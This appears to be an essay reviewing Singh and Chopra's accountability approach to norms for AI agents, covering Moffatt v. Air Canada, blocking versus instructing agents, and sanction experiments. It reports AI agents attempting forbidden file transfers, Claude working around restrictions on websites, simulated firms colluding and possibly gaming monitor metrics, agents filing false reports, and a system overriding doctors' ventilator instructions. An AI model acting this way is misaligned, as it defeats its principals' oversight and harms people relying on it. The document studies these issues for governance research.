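Singh and Chopra treat an organisation as a principal like any other, so it can owe things and break its promises. A compact between the organisation and its members states what each may expect of the other. Organisations can sit inside larger ones, and the outermost is either a self-contained organisation, such as Bitcoin, or a real society. They describe this nesting as a source of identity. A bank, for instance, relies on the national identification that regulations require of each depositor.

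The same nesting could handle complaints. The marketplace could make its refund promise within a trade association or under a public consumer agency, which would hear Custer's case. If the outermost organisation is a state, the last resort is an ordinary court, and the compact gives Custer a clear record to take there. A self-contained organisation offers no further appeal, so its unhappy members can only leave or split the system, as Ethereum's users did after the DAO attack. Nesting can move the final decision away from an interested party, but only if the members accept an outside authority.

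### Sanctions and reputation

A compact can provide for a sanction, but someone has to impose it. Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues define a sanction as a positive or negative reaction to someone keeping or breaking a norm (*Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems*, 2016).

In one of Singh and Chopra's examples, three neighbours agree to pool their solar power for a better price. Mary neglects to maintain her panels, and the group misses its target. John has had good dealings with Mary and lets it pass. Joseph has no such experience and tells other people that she is unreliable. A fixed penalty would have left neither man a choice about how to respond.

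Such responses have little effect on anonymous parties like the two strangers swapping tokens. Singh's 2011 slides, *Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, describe the threat of expulsion as an organisation's main hold over its members. That threat works only if membership is worth keeping. In the article, membership addresses anonymity by giving each participant an identity for everything they do within the organisation, though this doesn't have to be a legal name. Singh and Chopra mention social services for drug users, which may stay self-contained to protect the people they help.

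A pseudonym can therefore be enough for accountability if the organisation can stop people from enrolling twice. But expulsion will not deter a seller who planned to take the $900 and leave. A deposit would be a better safeguard against that seller, but if a program seizes it automatically, the parties are relying on regimentation again.

Singh and Chopra also propose using reputation as a remedy, so that keeping a norm should raise other people's trust in a party to keep similar norms, and violating one should lower it. This conflicts with their account of the nurse, Bob. His violation stays on the record even if the investigators reward him, so another hospital that judged by violations alone would rank him below a nurse who had kept the rule and let Charlie die. The hospital would do better to use the investigators' findings, which the blockchain can also record as events.

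Singh and Chopra acknowledge that a blockchain removes the need for trust only to the extent that the institutions around it are trustworthy and protect people from wrongdoing. Custer can safely send $900 to a seller he has never met if he has good reason to believe the marketplace will refund him.

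## What the argument means for AI agents

In later work, Singh and Chopra apply these ideas to agents built on language models, which can book, buy and send things when given software tools. The principal is still accountable for what its agent does.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A Canadian small-claims case tested whether a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for $1,630.36 in total. The airline refused Moffatt's later claim for the reduced fare, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words."

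In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the argument in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission." He held the airline responsible for everything on its website and awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

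The tribunal's result fits Singh and Chopra's view better than its reasoning does. Rivers treated the chatbot as part of a website, no different from a static page. He decided the case on negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt won because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. On Singh and Chopra's view, a principal would be responsible for its agent even if it had taken reasonable care, but the tribunal did not have to consider that situation.

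### Blocking an agent and instructing it

A company uses regimentation when it takes away an agent's payment tool or runs the agent on a closed network. It uses regulation when it instructs the agent not to send client files outside the firm, because the agent can still send them. The company may also owe its clients a duty to keep the files private and have to compensate them if it fails. Clients can complain to the company only on the basis of that duty, since the instruction is between the company and its own software.

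Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, compared instructions with blocking. In each simulated episode, an agent working for one organisation had a task that involved a restricted file. It could give the task to a colleague or, often for a higher payoff, to an outside specialist who was not supposed to receive the file without permission. Abdullah X tested four language models and ran each arrangement 384 times.

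| Arrangement | Episodes with a violation | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| No rule given | 46 (12.0%) | 86.5% |
| Brief instruction | 27 (7.0%) | 90.9% |
| Detailed instruction | 0 | 95.1% |
| Detailed instruction plus the file's original permission | 7 (1.8%) | 93.5% |
| Weaker blocking program | 22 (5.7%) | 93.2% |
| Stronger blocking program | 0 | 95.6% |

Under the detailed instruction, no agent attempted a forbidden transfer. Under the stronger blocking program, agents attempted a forbidden transfer in 51 episodes, and the program stopped them every time. In 44 of those episodes, the agent then finished the task in a permitted way. The weaker program failed because it relied on a less trustworthy record of permissions, so regimentation has the same weakness as an evaluator that receives false events. Abdullah X declines to rank instructions and blocking in general.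 The experiment included no penalties.

### The late train

*Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems*, by De Vos, Fornara and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. There, Singh, Chopra and eight others proposed "social agentic systems", in which software agents represent norms explicitly and communicate about them, including the consequences of breaking them. The agents may deviate from a norm when necessary and can negotiate exceptions.

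In the group's example, Jaime from the University of São Paulo and Pınar from Utrecht University have promised to meet at Dagstuhl on the Sunday evening before a seminar. They plan to share a taxi from the nearest station. Utrecht University requires its staff to travel by train to any city less than 700 km away. Pınar's train is late, and the taxi service is closed from 20:00 until Monday morning. She could take an earlier train or break the university's rule and fly.

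The group's imagined agent rejects the flight because it breaks the rule. The agent then uses a language model to produce two more reasons, that flying would be uncomfortable in the circumstances and a poor use of public resources, and gives these to both travellers as an explanation. It works out that the new taxi time is only slightly outside the taxi firm's hours, so it phones the firm and negotiates a later pickup.

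So the agent does not break a norm, since there is nothing wrong with asking a taxi firm to stay open. The case is harder if the firm refuses. Utrecht could still excuse Pınar from the train rule, or Jaime could release her from the meeting, and because each norm records who is owed what, the agent would know whom to ask. But if neither replied in time, somebody would have to choose which norm to break. The group allows the agent to choose or to ask its user. Who chooses matters because Pınar would have to answer to Utrecht for a flight she might not have chosen.

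The group also discusses Air Canada's chatbot. It suggests keeping an agent's commitments in a database so that the agent can take account of what it has already promised. A separate component could check each message and block or change it before it is sent. That component would be a form of regimentation, so the proposal combines both methods. The group has not built the system and leaves open how to test whether the component works.

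### Protocols, commitments and "hard guardrails"

*Agentic AI Needs Interaction-Oriented Programming* (Chopra and Singh, 2025), the slides for a talk Chopra gave in August 2025, goes into more technical detail. Each principal has its own independently built agent, and the agents share a protocol, a formal description of the messages they can exchange. In the slides' example, a seller makes an offer, and the buyer can accept it and tell a bank to pay. The seller then ships the goods or refunds the money.

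The protocol specifies what information an agent needs before it can send each of these messages, but does not put them in a fixed order. The seller can therefore ship at any time after making the offer, even before the buyer accepts, but can give a refund only after the bank has transferred the money. A checking program found 658 ways for the sale to proceed.

The commitments are written separately. One requires the seller to ship if payment arrives in time, and another requires a refund if the seller violates the first. A programmer can write a rule that makes the seller's agent ship an item in stock when the seller is close to violating the first commitment. Azorus, a 2025 programming system by Chopra, Baldoni, Christie and Singh, supports agents that check the state of a commitment and act on it. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) lists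 Azorus as being in alpha, an early stage of development. The talk described using language models with such programs as a direction for future work.

On a 2026 panel slide in *Norms and declarative protocols ↦ Multiagentic AI*, Chopra credits this approach with "hard guardrails" and other AI agents with "soft guardrails". He does not explain the terms there, and a hard guardrail sounds like the opposite of a violable norm. He may mean that the protocol is the hard guardrail and the commitments are still violable. In the sale, the protocol lets the seller's agent send a shipment message or a refund message but never both. A protocol like this could keep the marketplace from both shipping Custer the goods and refunding his money. But it would not force anyone to send either message, so the seller could still break the promise.

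### Whether software should decide to break a rule

The report by De Vos and colleagues includes a stricter design by Ken Satoh, another member of the Dagstuhl group. His design treats legal norms as hard constraints and ethical norms as soft ones. When circumstances change, the agent discards every plan that would break the law and chooses the most ethical of the rest.

Such an agent could make an exception in an emergency only if its legal rules already included one. Laws often include exceptions, so the design is less rigid than it sounds, but somebody has to encode them correctly. Satoh proposes using a language model to translate legal rules from ordinary language into logic. The agent could not override a translation error, such as the missing consent test in the nurse example.

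AI companies have also written rules for their models. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's September draft requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The company had not yet used the draft in training. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) mostly explains why Claude models should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

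Microsoft's rule is violable in the technical sense, because a model can still break a written rule even though it has no permission to do so. This is compatible with Singh and Chopra's argument, since they defend the autonomy of principals and do not require software to have the same freedom. Under Microsoft's rule, Pınar's agent would tell her that it could not get her to the meeting by permitted means. She could then book the flight herself, knowing that she was breaking the rule and would have to explain why.

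This works less well when nobody is available to decide. If an AI agent had been in Bob's place while Charlie was unconscious, it would have had to stop. A hospital could reduce this risk by listing in advance the rules an agent may break in an emergency. The ethicist Judith Simon would probably want a short list, since she told the Dagstuhl seminar that ethics requires judgment and that people can't delegate it to machines.

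### Harm that a remedy cannot undo

Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, argue that an unwanted action can be worse than no action. Other agents may build on the result before the user notices, and somebody then has to work out which later actions to undo. If the agent had stopped and asked, the user could have solved the problem immediately. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will be enough to govern agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale.

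Irreversible harm is a good reason to block some actions. Money could make up for Moffatt's loss, but it can't make a leaked medical file secret again. Singh and Chopra already accept automatic checks on the shared record, so they could consistently accept blocking irreversible actions too, especially those that there is rarely a good reason to take.

But Bob's disclosure of Charlie's data was also irreversible, and it saved Charlie's life. Some hospitals handle such cases with "break-the-glass" access, which lets staff bypass a block in an emergency and justify the override later. The same arrangement could stop an AI agent from sending the data while still letting a nurse send it.

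### Whether sanctions affect AI agents

Sanctions deter an agent only if it responds to them. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested this with a public goods game, in which four players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. In one version, players could punish one another. The option to punish raised people's final-round contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered those of language-model agents by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Some models punished generous players more than selfish ones. Some of the models tested had only 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently.

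In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents could choose between a group that punished free riders and one that did not. According to the summary in *PAVE* (2026), reasoning models consistently chose the group without punishment and exploited it, while GPT-4o agents joined the other group and cooperated.

Sanctions worked much better in an experiment reported in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). Language models ran two competing firms that each decided how much of two products to make. The firms could collude by each making only one product and leaving the other to its rival. The researchers ran 90 simulations with no rule, 90 with a written ban on collusion, and 90 with a program that watched the market and imposed penalties. The program began with warnings, then took 35 to 100 percent of a firm's profit for the round, and could finally suspend the firm.

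Severe collusion occurred in 50 percent of the runs without a rule, 44.4 percent of those with the written ban, and 5.6 percent of those with penalties. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reason that a penalty is sufficient to deter a firm if

*pS* ≥ Δπ

where *p* is the probability that the firm is caught, *S* is what the penalty costs it, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. The robot arm that gained 1 by breaking its rule needed a penalty of only just over 1 because the model assumed certain punishment. With a 50 percent chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be above 2.

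The program detected collusion partly from how concentrated the market was, and the researchers used similar measures to judge the results. The firms may therefore have learned to keep those measures low without competing much harder. The firms also received a notice about their status every round, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the fines from the effect of the reminders.

The written ban had little effect here, whereas Abdullah X's detailed instruction prevented every violation. One likely reason is that sending a file is a single recognisable action, while dividing up a market happens gradually and remains profitable. This explanation is tentative because the experiments also used different models and instructions.

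Agents can abuse the procedure for imposing sanctions. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, let competing agents report one another for breaking norms. In the simplest version, a single report removed the accused agent. Agents trained on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice, falsely reported their rivals. In two of the three simulated environments, the system removed well-behaved agents almost as fast as badly behaved ones.

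Ye and Steinhardt's most consistent solution gives each agent a reliability score:

ρ = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*))

Here *v* is the number of an agent's reports that a checker has confirmed, *f* is the number the checker has rejected, and *k* sets how severe the penalty is. If *k* is 3, a new agent's score of 2/3 falls to 1/3 after one false report and 1/6 after two, and its later reports carry less weight. This method came first or second in 11 of 12 settings. If the shared record was accurate, a compact would have some protection against false complaints because anyone could check them against it.

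These experiments penalised the software or a simulated firm. None tested penalties on the person or company behind a real agent, though those penalties matter most in Singh and Chopra's approach, and none compared a compact with hard limits. The person or company may respond to a complaint even if the software does not. For example, before the case was decided, Air Canada told Moffatt that it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

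Accountability can also improve the rules. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, argue that Chopra and Singh's norms and commitments are important but not enough, because agents also need to explain themselves and answer questions. They imagine an earthquake relief robot that arrives late because its map is missing an obstacle. When the operator asks why it did not request a new map, the robot replies that its rules allow a request only if the current map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator changes the limit to one hour. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, similarly propose recording some sanctioned violations as evidence that a rule needs reform.

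### Responsibility spread over many parties

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, describe a hospital system that reassigns ventilators against the doctors' instructions, after which a patient dies. The doctors did not make the decision, and the developer could not have foreseen it. Tibebu and Shemtaga set four conditions for dividing responsibility among individual parties:

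- A party is responsible only if it helped cause the outcome.
- Its share cannot exceed what it was able to foresee.
- At least one party has a significant share.
- The shares add up to the whole.

Tibebu and Shemtaga prove, within their mathematical model, that no division of responsibility can meet all four conditions once the AI agents are autonomous enough and they and people influence one another in a loop. Roughly, each party's share is limited by what it can foresee, and the parties can foresee too little for their shares to add up to the whole. They suggest shared forms of responsibility instead, and point to the legal rule that lets a court hold several defendants jointly liable for one harm.

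Singh and Chopra's norms avoid the problem by dropping the limit on foreseeability. A commitment specifies in advance who must answer if something goes wrong, whoever caused it. The hospital could promise patients that ventilators will go where the doctors' instructions require. If a ventilator went elsewhere, the hospital would have broken that commitment, whatever its software had done. The patient's family could then hold the hospital to account, although the violation would not show that it was to blame. Because the law may require only reasonable care, as it did in Moffatt's case, the hospital would have to accept the stricter duty in its agreement with patients. It could protect itself by requiring a similar commitment from the developer.
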